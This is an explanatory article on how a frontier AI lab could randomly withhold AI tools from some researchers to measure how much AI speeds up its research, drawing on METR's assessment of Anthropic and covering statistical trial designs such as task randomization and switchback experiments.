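# Randomly withholding AI tools from researchers at frontier AI labs

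## Why a lab might take AI tools away from some researchers at random

In a withholding program, an AI company repeatedly picks some of its researchers, or some of their work, at random to go without AI help for a set time. It then compares their results with those of colleagues who kept their tools, and the difference is an estimate of how much AI help contributes to research. No company has publicly said that it runs such a program. Interest in the idea has grown because the leading AI companies now credit their own models with a large part of their progress, and almost nobody outside them can check this claim.

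Frontier labs are firms, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. AI research and development (AI R&D) is the work of improving those models and making them safe. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides this work into four activities: finding and ranking research ideas, designing experiments (which includes writing code and assembling data), running them, and analysing the results. AI models can help with all four, and their use is best documented in coding. In August 2026 Anthropic said that its model Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into its production codebases, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

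A lab might want to measure how much AI tools speed up its researchers because of a possible feedback loop. If AI models make AI researchers faster, better models arrive sooner, and those models may make the researchers faster again. Chan and colleagues expect faster progress to bring forward both the benefits of AI and destructive capabilities, such as help with weapons of mass destruction. Safety research may be harder to speed up than work on raw capability, because success in safety is harder to measure. Governments and labour markets also move more slowly. A shortage of computing power for experiments, or difficulty fitting AI tools into real work, could weaken the loop, so its strength today is an empirical question.

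### The missing comparison

A claim that AI doubled a researcher's speed compares how fast they worked with AI to how fast they would have done the same work without it. Nobody can observe both, so every claim about a speed-up relies on an estimate of the speed without AI, whether or not the estimate is stated. Heavy use of AI therefore doesn't show how much it speeds people up.

Estimates of how much AI speeds up work can be wrong when people choose which tasks to use it for. Suppose an easy programming task takes four hours by hand and two with AI, and a hard one takes six hours by hand and three with AI. AI halves the time for both. But if programmers use AI for the easy tasks and do the hard ones by hand, the recorded times will be two hours per task with AI and six without, and a manager who compares them will conclude that AI makes people three times as fast. This error is called selection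 bias, and it occurs because the tasks done with AI differ from those done without it.

Tossing a coin for each task, heads for AI and tails for no AI, removes this bias because both groups will have roughly equal numbers of easy and hard tasks. Tasks now average about two and a half hours with AI and five without, so the ratio is close to its true value of two. Statisticians call the tasks done without AI the control group, and the coin toss random assignment. The method works even if nobody knows which tasks are easy. That is its main advantage over correcting the records afterwards, which accounts only for differences that somebody thought to write down. With sixty tasks, one group may still get several more hard ones than the other by chance, so researchers report a range along with the estimate, usually the 95% confidence interval. If they repeated the study many times, about 95% of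 the intervals they calculated would contain the true value.

Researchers call the ratio in this example uplift, meaning how many times faster a person works with AI than without it. Acceleration is how many times faster a whole lab progresses with AI than without it. It is usually much smaller than uplift because a lab's progress depends on more than how fast its staff work.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

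The most thorough public attempt to estimate acceleration inside a lab is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) published on 5 November 2026. METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley funded by donations. It takes no payment from AI companies for its work, though it does accept access to their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data on model training and computing power, test scores for unreleased models, and the company's own analyses and forecasts. They also interviewed employees.

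The main measurement compares Anthropic's recent progress with its earlier progress. The company keeps an index, AECI, modelled on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks (standard tests of what models can do) into one number. METR estimated that since October 2025 this index had grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall judgment was that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure near 1.3 or near 3 would not have surprised METR.

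Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's highly uncertain estimate that AI accounts for around 80% of the current acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the most obvious rival explanation, was not the cause, but it named several others. Causes other than AI had probably played a large part when the pace picked up in late 2025. Growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later year look fast. The index also favours tasks with checkable answers. METR saw possible errors in the other direction too, since some growth rates had risen further in recent months and the index had sometimes understated real-world effects.

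In effect, Anthropic before October 2025 served as the control group for Anthropic afterwards. The period with AI tools was not chosen at random, so the effect of AI is mixed with the effects of anything else that changed at the company around the same time. In the summary of its evidence, METR lists benchmark trends, compute data, interviews and surveys, but no randomized comparison of work with and without AI.

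The evidence on individual researchers is weaker. In interviews and informal Slack polls, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model rated themselves on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what staff using Claude Mythos 5 had reported a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Infobae reported that METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and because one person's gain is not the same as the company's. METR (2026) had made a similar complaint in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that a staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. It cited the sample size, the coarseness and framing of the questions, and its own earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers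 to such surveys.

Records of output avoid the problem of self-assessment, but they can overstate productivity gains. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, put that figure through several standard economic models, and every one gave an uplift above 2 from coding agents alone. Kwa (2026) presented this as his own opinion, noted that others at METR disagreed, and said that Claude had checked the mathematics but no other person had. He also had to assume that the new code matches the old in quality and verbosity. If AI writes longer code to do the same job, part of the eightfold rise is padding, and code counts alone do not show how much.

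Outsiders cannot check METR's reasoning on the main points, because Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and, according to METR, removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Researchers at both organisations could see that evidence and were still unsure how to fit it together. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that details of what drives the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He also wrote that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much".

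A randomized result would probably suffer less from this conflict. Suppose a lab announced that its researchers finish a typical task two and a half times as fast with AI, give or take a half. Competitors would learn how much AI helps at that lab but very little about how it helps. Outsiders could judge the figure by the rules of the trial without seeing any training data. Chan and colleagues rate the sensitivity of such experiments as low to moderate, but they are referring to harm to a company's marketing or public alarm, and a lab may have other reasons not to publish.

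### Anthropic's twofold threshold

An estimate close to 2 is awkward for Anthropic in particular, because its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous capabilities, contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, describes the July 2026 version in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). According to Cotra, Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects capabilities progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI R&D. The doubling must also plausibly result from AI automating the research, not from faster growth in compute or other inputs.

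Judgments about this threshold have shifted within a few months. In August Anthropic said that it did not yet believe its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI, Benzinga reported. METR later examined the public and private versions of Anthropic's risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. It also wrote that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration", as KSL quoted it. Published estimates of the acceleration rose too, from at least 1.5 in Anthropic's document for Opus 5.5 to about 1.7 in the one for Haiku 5.5 and then to METR's 1.9, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential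 RSI in 2027*. METR attributed the last increase to its inclusion of unreleased models. By early November Anthropic was telling prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra argued that it already had.

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is too wide to distinguish between them. The baselines also do not quite match. Anthropic's policy refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI mattered much, while METR used the average rate from March 2024 to October 2025. If that period was unusually slow, the ratio under the policy would be lower than 1.9, and if AI was already helping then, the ratio to a pace without any AI would be higher. It is also uncertain how much of the acceleration is due to AI. On the simplest reading of the 80% share, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so the acceleration due to AI alone is about 1.7.

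A withholding program cannot measure a whole lab's acceleration, because there is no identical lab working without AI to compare it with. It can measure uplift, and Cotra estimates how much uplift a doubled pace of progress would require. Capabilities grow through better algorithms and more training compute. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast for overall progress to double in pace, and she suggests a factor of about 2.5 to 3. (This range assumes algorithms supplied between two-thirds and half of past progress. If their share was *s*, the required factor is 1 + 1/*s*.) She then uses a factor of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's part in it.

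Researchers need compute to test their ideas, so better algorithms depend on compute as well as labour. Cotra assumes a Cobb–Douglas relation, in which algorithmic progress is proportional to the square root of labour times the square root of experiment compute. With compute held fixed, increasing algorithmic progress by a factor of 2 to 3 takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. Sustaining the faster pace takes more and more labour as the easy improvements run out, and she puts the present requirement at perhaps 10 times. She notes that this is surprisingly close to the factor of 12 that Anthropic's staff report.

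The match is weaker support than it seems because it depends on the power assigned to labour, and no one has published a measurement of that power from inside a frontier lab. With a power of 0.7 instead of 0.5, the same step gives an uplift of 2.7 to 4.8. A trial would measure the uplift, and the lab's overall speed could then be calculated from it. On Cotra's assumptions, with algorithms accounting for half of past progress and diminishing returns ignored, an uplift of 4 implies that the whole lab moves 1.5 times as fast, and an uplift of 9 implies 2.0. People can easily make errors of that size when they guess their own speed, and here an error that large is the difference between a lab well short of its threshold and one that has reached it. The trial would replace the least reliable input, but the final figure would still depend on a model because the trial would not measure the power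 of labour or the share of progress due to algorithms.

### Proposals for randomized trials

Several researchers want randomized evidence of this kind, but their proposals differ from a standing program. Chan and colleagues propose fourteen metrics for tracking the automation of AI R&D, including "AI R&D Performance RCTs" (randomized controlled trials). These trials would compare people working alone, AI systems working alone, and people working with AI under set rules for who does what. They would use evaluation tasks, such as replicating a machine-learning paper, rather than a lab's live work. Running them separately on safety and capabilities tasks could show whether AI helps one kind of research more than the other.

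Chan and colleagues rate the feasibility of these trials as moderate, because skilled participants are expensive and the groups need matching tasks. They advise companies that want to compare progress in safety and capabilities to begin with benchmark tests and staff surveys, which take much less effort. They also acknowledge that a test task lacks the ambiguous goals and long horizons of real research, that the gap between groups varies with the participants' expertise, and that results from different years are hard to compare because the people differ. Trials on live work would avoid the artificial task but would take tools away from people with deadlines.

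METR has tried randomly withholding AI tools from programmers outside the labs. It argued in 2025 that a large speed-up among working developers could be an early sign of faster AI research. But it judged its follow-up trial unreliable, mainly because more and more developers declined to take part if they had to work without AI (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*).

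A single trial, even a good one, measures uplift for only one generation of tools. If staff estimates of uplift can double within a few months, a trial that takes half a year to recruit for, run and analyse describes models that the lab has already replaced. A standing program randomizes again every week or month under the same rules, so its results show whether uplift is rising and how fast. For a feedback loop, that matters more than the level of uplift on any one date. Tracking the trend also reduces the effect of some errors. If participants are always somewhat keener on AI than their colleagues, the resulting bias largely cancels out when one month is compared with another, as long as it stays the same size.

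The most recent trial in this line compared two AI models and had no group working without AI, so it leaves open how much either model adds to what people can do unaided. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes the pilot, which METR published on 30 November 2026. The organisers randomly assigned each participant one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or Opus 4.6. Participants had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script (a program that adapts an existing model to a new purpose) run faster. People with Fable 5 reached the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 on this one task.

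## What is withheld and what the comparison measures

To measure how much AI adds to unaided work, a lab must first decide what counts as unaided. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with sixteen people who had run trials of AI's effect on human performance. Some trials limited the control group to basic internet search or tools without AI, while others let participants consult human experts or use different software. One interviewee pointed out that programmers had autocomplete before GitHub's Copilot assistant, so a control group always has some technology and uplift is always relative to it. The paper recommends naming the workflow that AI displaces and, where possible, agreeing on standard control conditions for common settings.

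A withholding program defines its withheld condition by writing down which tools are banned, which are allowed, how to treat material that AI produced earlier, and when the restriction starts and ends. Two labs with identical tools and equally good researchers can report different uplifts if they define this condition differently.

### From no agents to no AI at all

A lab could set the restriction at any of five levels. Each row of the table adds to the bans above it.

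| Newly banned | Still allowed | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous agents, which carry out tasks of many steps with little supervision | Coding assistants, chatbots, AI search, AI-run infrastructure | What delegating whole tasks adds to working alongside AI |
| Coding assistants, including autocomplete | Chatbots, AI search, AI-run infrastructure | What AI that works directly on the code adds to a chatbot |
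| Chatbots | AI search, AI-run infrastructure | What AI adds to a search engine that uses AI |
| AI search, on the web and in internal documents | AI-run infrastructure | What all the AI that a researcher knowingly uses adds |
| AI-run infrastructure, such as AI that reviews code or restarts failed training runs | Ordinary software | What all AI adds, including AI in the background |

The measured effect of AI depends on which tools a lab withholds. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) estimated how successive generations of coding tools affected commits, which are saved changes to a codebase. Autocomplete raised commits by 40%, interactive agents brought the cumulative gain to 140%, and autonomous agents brought it to 180%. If a lab's staff gained the same and the lab banned all three tools for some of them, staff with the tools would make 2.8 times as many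 commits as staff without them. The ratio would be 2.0 (2.8 ÷ 1.4) if the lab banned only the two kinds of agent, and about 1.2 (2.8 ÷ 2.4) if it banned only autonomous agents.

Mild bans show small effects because people switch to the nearest tool they still have. For example, a programmer without a coding assistant can paste the code into a chatbot. A mild ban is enough if a lab wants to know whether agents are worth their cost, but measuring how much AI speeds up its research requires one of the stricter levels. The fourth level is probably the strictest that a lab could enforce for only some of its staff, because AI in the background serves everyone at once.

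The tools available to researchers who keep access also need to be defined. Paskov and colleagues warn that an AI system can change during a trial without anyone telling the researchers, through a new model version or a stricter safety filter. If the change reaches everyone at once, the comparison stays fair, but the result describes a changing set of tools rather than one model. Labs change their tools quickly. Three of Anthropic's unreleased models finished training between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express. A program would therefore have to record which models participants could use in each period.

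### Three hard cases

A researcher who spends a week without AI may still rely on code that AI wrote earlier, such as a test suite from last month. Banning that code would mean rebuilding part of the codebase by hand, which no lab would do for an experiment. The practical rule is to withhold AI during the week and allow only what it made before the lab drew the names. If the cut-off were Monday morning instead, people who learned on Friday that they had been picked could spend the weekend having agents write their code for the week. Under this rule the program measures the value of current AI help but not of earlier help, so it underestimates AI's total contribution.

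A colleague's AI-written library is harder to classify. If it existed before the draw, the same rule covers it. If the colleague writes it during the week and releases it to the whole team, the lab should probably allow it and accept that the researcher gets some AI help, because banning it would cut the researcher off from ordinary shared work. But if the researcher asks the colleague to have an agent write it, the researcher is getting around the restriction. The rule can allow anything released to the team and forbid such requests.

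The last case is an AI model that reviews every code change. The Decoder reports that Anthropic has one, and that human code review had already become a bottleneck there. Switching it off for people in the withheld condition would send their code to human reviewers, who would have less time for their own work. Some of those reviewers would be in the comparison group, and their lost time would make AI look less useful than it is. Leaving the reviewer on for everybody avoids this, and the experiment then measures the uplift from personal tools in a lab that already has AI review. A reviewer that proposes corrected code does the job of a coding assistant, so people in the withheld condition should see its objections but not its corrections.

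Some AI systems should stay on at every level of the ban because their purpose is safety. At Anthropic, for example, an online monitor checks AI agents' actions before they take effect, and there is no reason for a trial to interfere with it.

### What "without AI" means when AI does most of the work

These rules assume that a recognisable kind of work remains without the tools. Anthropic's own figures cast some doubt on this. In September 2026 the company published a prototype R&D Automation Index, described in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. It uses the research institute Epoch AI's scale, from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works with no human in the loop). At AL3, AI collaborates and can do large portions of a task under close direction. At AL4, AI "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic put 26% of its measured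 AI R&D work in August at AL4, up from less than 1% in February, and more than 90% at AL3 or above. About 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on its most-used internal platform.

A lab could also define its ban as a maximum level on the same scale. A maximum of AL3 would still allow collaboration with AI and change only the 26% of work that AI leads. A maximum of AL0 would change more than 90% of all work. Researchers limited to AL0 would be working in a way that hardly anyone at the company still does, so part of their slowdown would reflect how unfamiliar that way of working had become.

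The program compares today's lab with and without its AI tools, which differs from comparing it with a lab that never had them. Researchers who have lost practice at writing code by hand, or who must work with code that AI wrote, will be slower without the tools than they would have been in 2022, which exaggerates the uplift. But they still benefit from AI-written tests, libraries and notes, which makes the uplift look too small. Nobody knows which error is larger. The mismatch matters for a threshold such as Anthropic's, which refers to the pace before AI contributed much, and a lab should state it next to the result.

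Some of the 30,000 agents may be in the middle of a job when a researcher's week without AI begins. Stopping them wastes the work they have done, and handing them to a colleague moves the AI help to someone else. The cleanest rule is to let running jobs finish but keep their output from the researcher until the week is over.

Randomly withholding AI tools requires people who use them in their work. This is still possible at Anthropic, which told METR that its research advances mainly with AI help and not through fully autonomous contributions, as Infobae reported. No measured area of work had reached AL5. At that level of automation, there would be nobody to withhold tools from, and a lab would have to assign some of the automated jobs to people instead.

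Anthropic's index can't replace a trial, because AI could lead a quarter of a lab's work and still save little time if people would have done that work quickly, or if checking it takes as long as doing it. Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal documents. It acknowledged that methods are not yet standardised and that using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

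The index can still help a lab write its rules. Epoch AI lists more than sixty AI R&D tasks in six categories and suggests that companies could sort their internal AI usage logs by task, for example "writing experiment code" or "deciding what experiment to run next". With such a list, a lab could say which tasks its ban affects most and check afterwards whether those were the tasks that slowed down.

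### Time saved, output per researcher and the lab's pace

Claims about AI speed-ups often mix up three quantities that can differ greatly: the time AI saves on a single task, the amount a researcher gets done in a week, and the pace of the whole lab's progress.

Take a project that needs 100 hours of a researcher's time without AI. Sixty of those hours go to work that AI can make three times faster, such as coding and data preparation, and forty go to work it cannot speed up, such as meetings and deciding what to try. With AI, the sixty hours shrink to twenty and the forty stay as they are, so the project takes sixty hours. The uplift on the AI-assisted tasks is 3, but the researcher's overall uplift is 100 ÷ 60, or about 1.67. In general, if AI speeds up a share *a* of the work by a factor *s*, then

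uplift = 1 / ((1 − *a*) + *a*/*s*),

which here is 1 / (0.4 + 0.2). Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Even if AI did its part of the work instantly, the uplift could not exceed 1 / 0.4, or 2.5. Anthropic says that it has met the law in practice: as Claude produced more code, human review became the constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

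The calculation assumes that the quality of the work and the mixture of tasks are the same with and without AI, and that the two kinds of work are done one after the other. If the researcher can do the forty hours of other work while agents do their part, and the agents need no attention, the project takes forty hours and the uplift is 2.5. The 60% is a share of the time the project takes *without* AI. Chan and colleagues include how researchers divide their time in their list of metrics that companies could track, but a lab that measures this today would, in this example, find its staff spending only a third of their hours on AI-assisted work (20 of 60). To get the right answer from today's hours, the lab has to average the speeds, weighted by the share of hours spent at each, which again gives 1.67 (1/3 × 3 + 2/3 × 1).

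In this lab, a trial on separate coding tasks would find an uplift of 3, while a trial that followed whole projects would find 1.67. Both would be correct, so a published uplift means little unless readers know what kind of work it covers. Confusing the two measures probably also inflates the uplift that researchers report in surveys. A researcher who has just watched AI finish a three-hour job in one hour may well report being three times as productive, forgetting that they spent the afternoon in meetings.

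The effect on the lab can be estimated from the effect on researchers using Cotra's assumption that, with compute held fixed, research progress scales with the square root of labour (an exponent of 0.5). If all researchers gain an uplift of 1.67, progress speeds up by a factor of about 1.29. An exponent of 0.3 would give 1.17, and 0.7 would give 1.43. If half of all progress comes from training compute that keeps growing at its old rate, the lab as a whole moves only about 1.15 times as fast, using the 0.5 exponent.

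*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, also distinguishes the speed of labour from the speed of overall progress. Its author doubted an Anthropic staff survey in which the median answer was a fourfold productivity gain. He guessed, with what he called low confidence and precision, that labour sped up by a factor of about 1.55, or about 1.75 for research engineering alone. If the pace of research scales with labour speed raised to the power of 0.5, a true uplift of 4 would double that pace, while an uplift of 1.55 would raise it by about a quarter. A randomized trial could distinguish an uplift of 4 from one of 1.55 much more easily than it could distinguish 1.55 from 1.75.

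### Why counting activity misleads

A program also has to choose what to compare. Every lab already records commits and lines of code automatically, but lines of code can overstate gains in productivity. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic argued that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development and that the evidence has to come from inside the companies. Part of its evidence was an eightfold rise in code per engineer, but The Decoder reports that Anthropic itself said this figure overstates the productivity gain.

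The study by Demirer and colleagues shows how large such an overstatement can be. They combined data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers with records of their AI use, and compared developers who took up a tool with similar developers who had not. According to MIT Sloan, the gains shrank at each later stage, from 180% for commits to about 50% for projects and 30% for releases. Quartz (2026) reports a wider gap, with 741% more lines of code and 20% more releases. Neither account explains why their release figures differ. Four app marketplaces had moderately more new apps but no increase in total use.

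The paper explains this as a weak-link effect, in which AI speeds up the writing of code but people still have to decide what to build, check it and release it. The estimated elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort is 0.25, which means that if AI effort becomes 10% cheaper relative to human effort, developers raise the ratio of AI to human effort by only about 2.5%. For illustration, in a standard production function with this elasticity and equal weight on both kinds of effort, tripling AI effort while human effort stays the same raises output by 24%, and unlimited AI effort raises it by only 26%.

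This was not a randomized trial, and developers chose when to adopt the tools, so some selection bias may remain. Most of them also work on ordinary software, where a release is a natural end point, and research has no exact equivalent. Releases may also lag behind code, so the gap between the two could narrow. But the pattern fits Kwa's argument about Anthropic's figures. If work other than coding were a strict bottleneck, faster coding could raise code output only up to a limit, which is 2.5 times in the example above. An eightfold rise would then mean that each piece of research now uses much more code than before.

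### Choosing an outcome

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns against outcome measures, such as speed and token counts, that are easy to score but do not capture the ability in question. It describes a well-run trial with a poorly chosen outcome measure as "a credible answer to the wrong question". Every outcome measure available to a research lab has this problem, though in different ways.

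The most direct measure is the time to finish a specified task. Before the random draw, the researcher writes down the task and what will count as finished, for example "reproduce this result within 2% on the new dataset". The ratio of the times with and without AI is the uplift, with no conversion needed. But faster work can be worse, and people may abandon the hardest tasks when they have no AI, which removes the cases where AI helped most. A lab can avoid unfinished tasks by fixing the hours and comparing how far people get, as METR did in its pilot with two models. Either way, the lab has to decide whether to count the researcher's active hours or calendar days, because an agent that works overnight saves active hours but may not reduce the number of days.

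Nate Rush, one of the researchers behind METR's 2025 trial with programmers, said in IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか？* ("Does AI really make coding faster?") that time saved is only one side of productivity and that no single metric is the right one. Quality ratings can measure part of what time saved leaves out. Experienced researchers score the finished work without knowing who had AI. This helps because participants always know whether they have their tools, so their expectations and mood affect the result. It is hard to blind raters, because AI-written prose and code are often recognisable. The lab could have everyone submit results in a fixed format, and ask raters to guess the condition to check whether the blinding worked. Ratings also cannot measure uplift by themselves, because a score of 7 against 6 does not translate into a number of times faster.

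The number of completed experiments can inflate in the same way as commits, although it sounds closest to what a research lab wants. Experiments differ enormously in size, and AI makes it easy to run many that nobody needed. The count also depends on compute. If researchers mostly wait for machines, people with and without AI may complete the same number, and the trial will show no uplift even though the AI users had more free time. The count is more informative if the lab includes only experiments that answered a question the researcher registered beforehand.

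For most labs, the best main outcome is probably the time taken to reach a result specified in advance. A rater who doesn't know whether AI was used should decide only whether the work meets the standard. The numbers of experiments and commits are still worth recording, because comparing them with the main outcome shows how much of the extra output leads to faster results. If AI users write three times as much code but finish their tasks only 1.5 times as fast, much of the extra code didn't speed up their work. The lab should pick the main outcome before it sees any data, or it will be tempted to publish whichever number suits it.

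*Principles and Guidelines* also offers a template for stating a result, which covers the population, condition, effect size, comparison, period and limits. For example, a lab might write (the numbers here are invented): "Among our research engineers, specified tasks took 1.7 times as long (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 2.2) in weeks without agents, coding assistants, chatbots or AI search as in weeks with the models available in October 2026. Other kinds of research and later models need separate evidence."

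### What a withholding program cannot measure

AI also changes which projects a lab takes on, and randomizing access does not capture that. The lab sets its research agenda knowing that most of its staff have AI, so it may start projects that suit AI and drop others. People in the withheld condition then have to work through an agenda made for people with tools. Suppose an engineer uses an agent to build a data viewer in two hours, when it would have taken forty by hand. A trial would record a 20-fold uplift and thirty-eight hours saved. But without AI nobody would have built the viewer, because it was not worth forty hours, so the gain is worth less than thirty-eight hours. The trial can also miss gains, because an important project that the lab would never have attempted by hand may never enter it.

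Labs can use models to generate training data or to grade other models' answers during training, which may produce better models even if researchers work no faster. Withholding a researcher's chatbot and agents doesn't stop these uses, so the trial would not measure their effect, however large it became.

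## Whether to randomize tasks, days, people or teams

A lab can randomize access to AI tools by task, by day or week, by person, or by team. Statisticians call this the unit of randomization. Smaller units give more comparisons, but they make it easier for work done with AI to affect work done without it. The choice also changes what the trial measures, since losing AI for one afternoon's task is a different experience from losing it for three months.

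### Tasks

A researcher lists the tasks they intend to do, with criteria for finishing each one and an estimate of how long it would take without AI. The lab then decides at random, separately for each task, whether they may use AI. The researcher records the hours they spend on each task, and the lab compares the two sets of tasks, adjusting for the estimates. METR (2026) used a similar method in its follow-up trial, which collected more than 800 tasks from 57 developers.

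When tasks are randomized, everyone does some with AI and some without, so differences in ability between people cancel out, and a few dozen people can supply hundreds of comparisons. But the result only estimates how much AI speeds up work that somebody has already decided to do. Some of METR's developers said they attempted different kinds of tasks once they had agents, and a task list fixed in advance misses part of that change.

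Randomizing tasks fails when researchers control which tasks go on the list, because they can leave off the ones they would hate to do by hand. They can also abandon a task after it is assigned to be done without AI, and one of METR's developers finished none of the tasks assigned to that condition. Overlapping work can also distort the recorded times. Suppose an agent spends two hours on a task that needs thirty minutes of the researcher's attention, and the researcher spends the other ninety minutes on a task without AI. If they log two hours for the agent's task, the trial records four times the attention it took. Knowledge also carries over between tasks, as when an agent's explanation of some code for one task shortens the next.

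### Days or weeks

The lab can instead randomize days or weeks. At the start of each period, it tosses a coin for each researcher to decide whether they will have AI tools during that period. After some months, it compares the periods with and without the tools. This is called a switchback experiment. Technology firms use this design when treating one unit can affect others, according to *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao, 2020). For example, a ride-hailing company that tries new prices on some of a city's drivers also changes conditions for the rest, so it switches the whole city back and forth between the old and new prices.

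A switchback captures AI's effect on a person's whole day, including which tasks they pick. Its weakness is carryover, the effect of one period on the next. Notes that an AI model wrote on Tuesday still help on an AI-free Wednesday, which makes AI look less useful than it is.

Bojinov and colleagues assume that carryover lasts a known number of periods, *m*. They compare periods that end a run of *m* + 1 periods with the treatment to periods that end an equally long run without it. If the lab tosses a coin too often to assign treatment, such runs are rare, and if it tosses too seldom, it has few independent draws. Bojinov and colleagues prove that, for the worst-case outcomes within fixed bounds, the best plan is to toss a fair coin about once per carryover length, with the first and last stretches twice as long. In a twelve-week trial with two weeks of carryover, the lab would toss at the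 start of weeks 1, 5, 7 and 9. Weeks 3, 4, 11 and 12 always count. Each week from 5 to 10 counts only if the latest toss matches the one before it, so on average seven of the twelve weeks are usable.

Overestimating how long the carryover lasts is safer than underestimating it. When it lasted two periods in the simulations, a design that assumed three still gave the right estimate on average, but with about 50% higher variance. A design that assumed one period gave an average estimate of 2 when the true effect was 3.

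A simpler remedy is a washout, in which the lab discards the data recorded shortly after each switch. *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (2022) analyses washouts for carryover that fades exponentially. If the effect of earlier AI help fell to 37% of its initial size after two working days (an invented figure), about 8% would remain after five. Without a washout, the error shrinks no faster than in proportion to the cube root of the trial's length, so halving it takes at least eight times as many weeks, compared with a little over four times as many with a washout.

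However, some carryover is part of the benefit, because AI-written tests and libraries keep saving time. *Data-Driven Switchback Experiments* (2024) defines the cumulative effect as the effect of the current treatment plus the effects of past ones. This cumulative effect approaches the effect of permanent treatment only as the treatment lasts longer. A lab that alternates single days would miss most of the benefit that builds up over weeks.

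### Postponed work

Bojinov and colleagues also assume that today's results do not depend on future assignments. That holds for a passenger who cannot know the next hour's fare, but it can fail for researchers who know the schedule in advance and can plan around it.

A researcher might have two coding tasks and two reading tasks to do over Thursday and Friday, with no AI allowed on Thursday. A coding task takes six hours by hand and two with AI, and a reading task takes two hours either way. If the researcher does one task of each kind per day, the same work takes eight hours on Thursday and four on Friday, so the uplift is 2. But if they know the schedule, they do both reading tasks on Thursday and both coding tasks on Friday. Each day then takes four hours, but they finish four hours' worth of work on Thursday and twelve on Friday, counting each task by how long it takes by hand, so the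 lab measures an uplift of 3.

The AI-free day has not slowed this researcher down, since they finish everything in eight hours, as they would have with AI on both days. A lab that compared only hours worked would find four on each day and conclude that AI makes no difference.

Concealing the schedule until the morning of each period stops researchers from doing their coding early, while they still have AI, but they can still put it off. If Thursday turns out to be AI-free, there is an even chance that Friday won't be. Longer periods help more, because a task that can easily wait a day may miss its deadline if it has to wait a month.

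The lab can also register tasks before the draw and count each one under its randomly assigned condition, regardless of when the researcher does it. In the example, the coding task registered for Thursday would count as a Thursday task even though the researcher did it on Friday with AI. Each day's registered tasks would then take four hours, and the measured uplift would drop to 1, which is too low instead of too high. It is better to keep the restriction on a task until the researcher finishes it, so that the researcher gains nothing by waiting.

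Research tasks often last for weeks, which also favours long periods. Suppose an experiment takes three weeks from design to analysis. If the lab tosses a coin every week, the chance that all three weeks fall under the same condition is one in four. If it tosses every working day, the chance is about one in 16,000. Any other experiment mixes the two conditions, so its finishing time can't be assigned to either. The lab could time smaller steps instead, but finishing a step faster does not always bring the final result forward. Long periods do mean fewer tosses, as each researcher gets 52 a year with one-week periods but only 13 with four-week periods.

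### People and teams

To randomize people, the lab pairs researchers with similar jobs, seniority and recent output, then randomly picks one of each pair to work without AI for a whole term, perhaps three months. Nobody switches during the term, so researchers gain little by postponing work until they get AI back, and there is time to finish a three-week experiment. People also have time to rearrange their projects and get used to working without AI again, which brings the estimate closer to what the lab would lose by giving up AI permanently.

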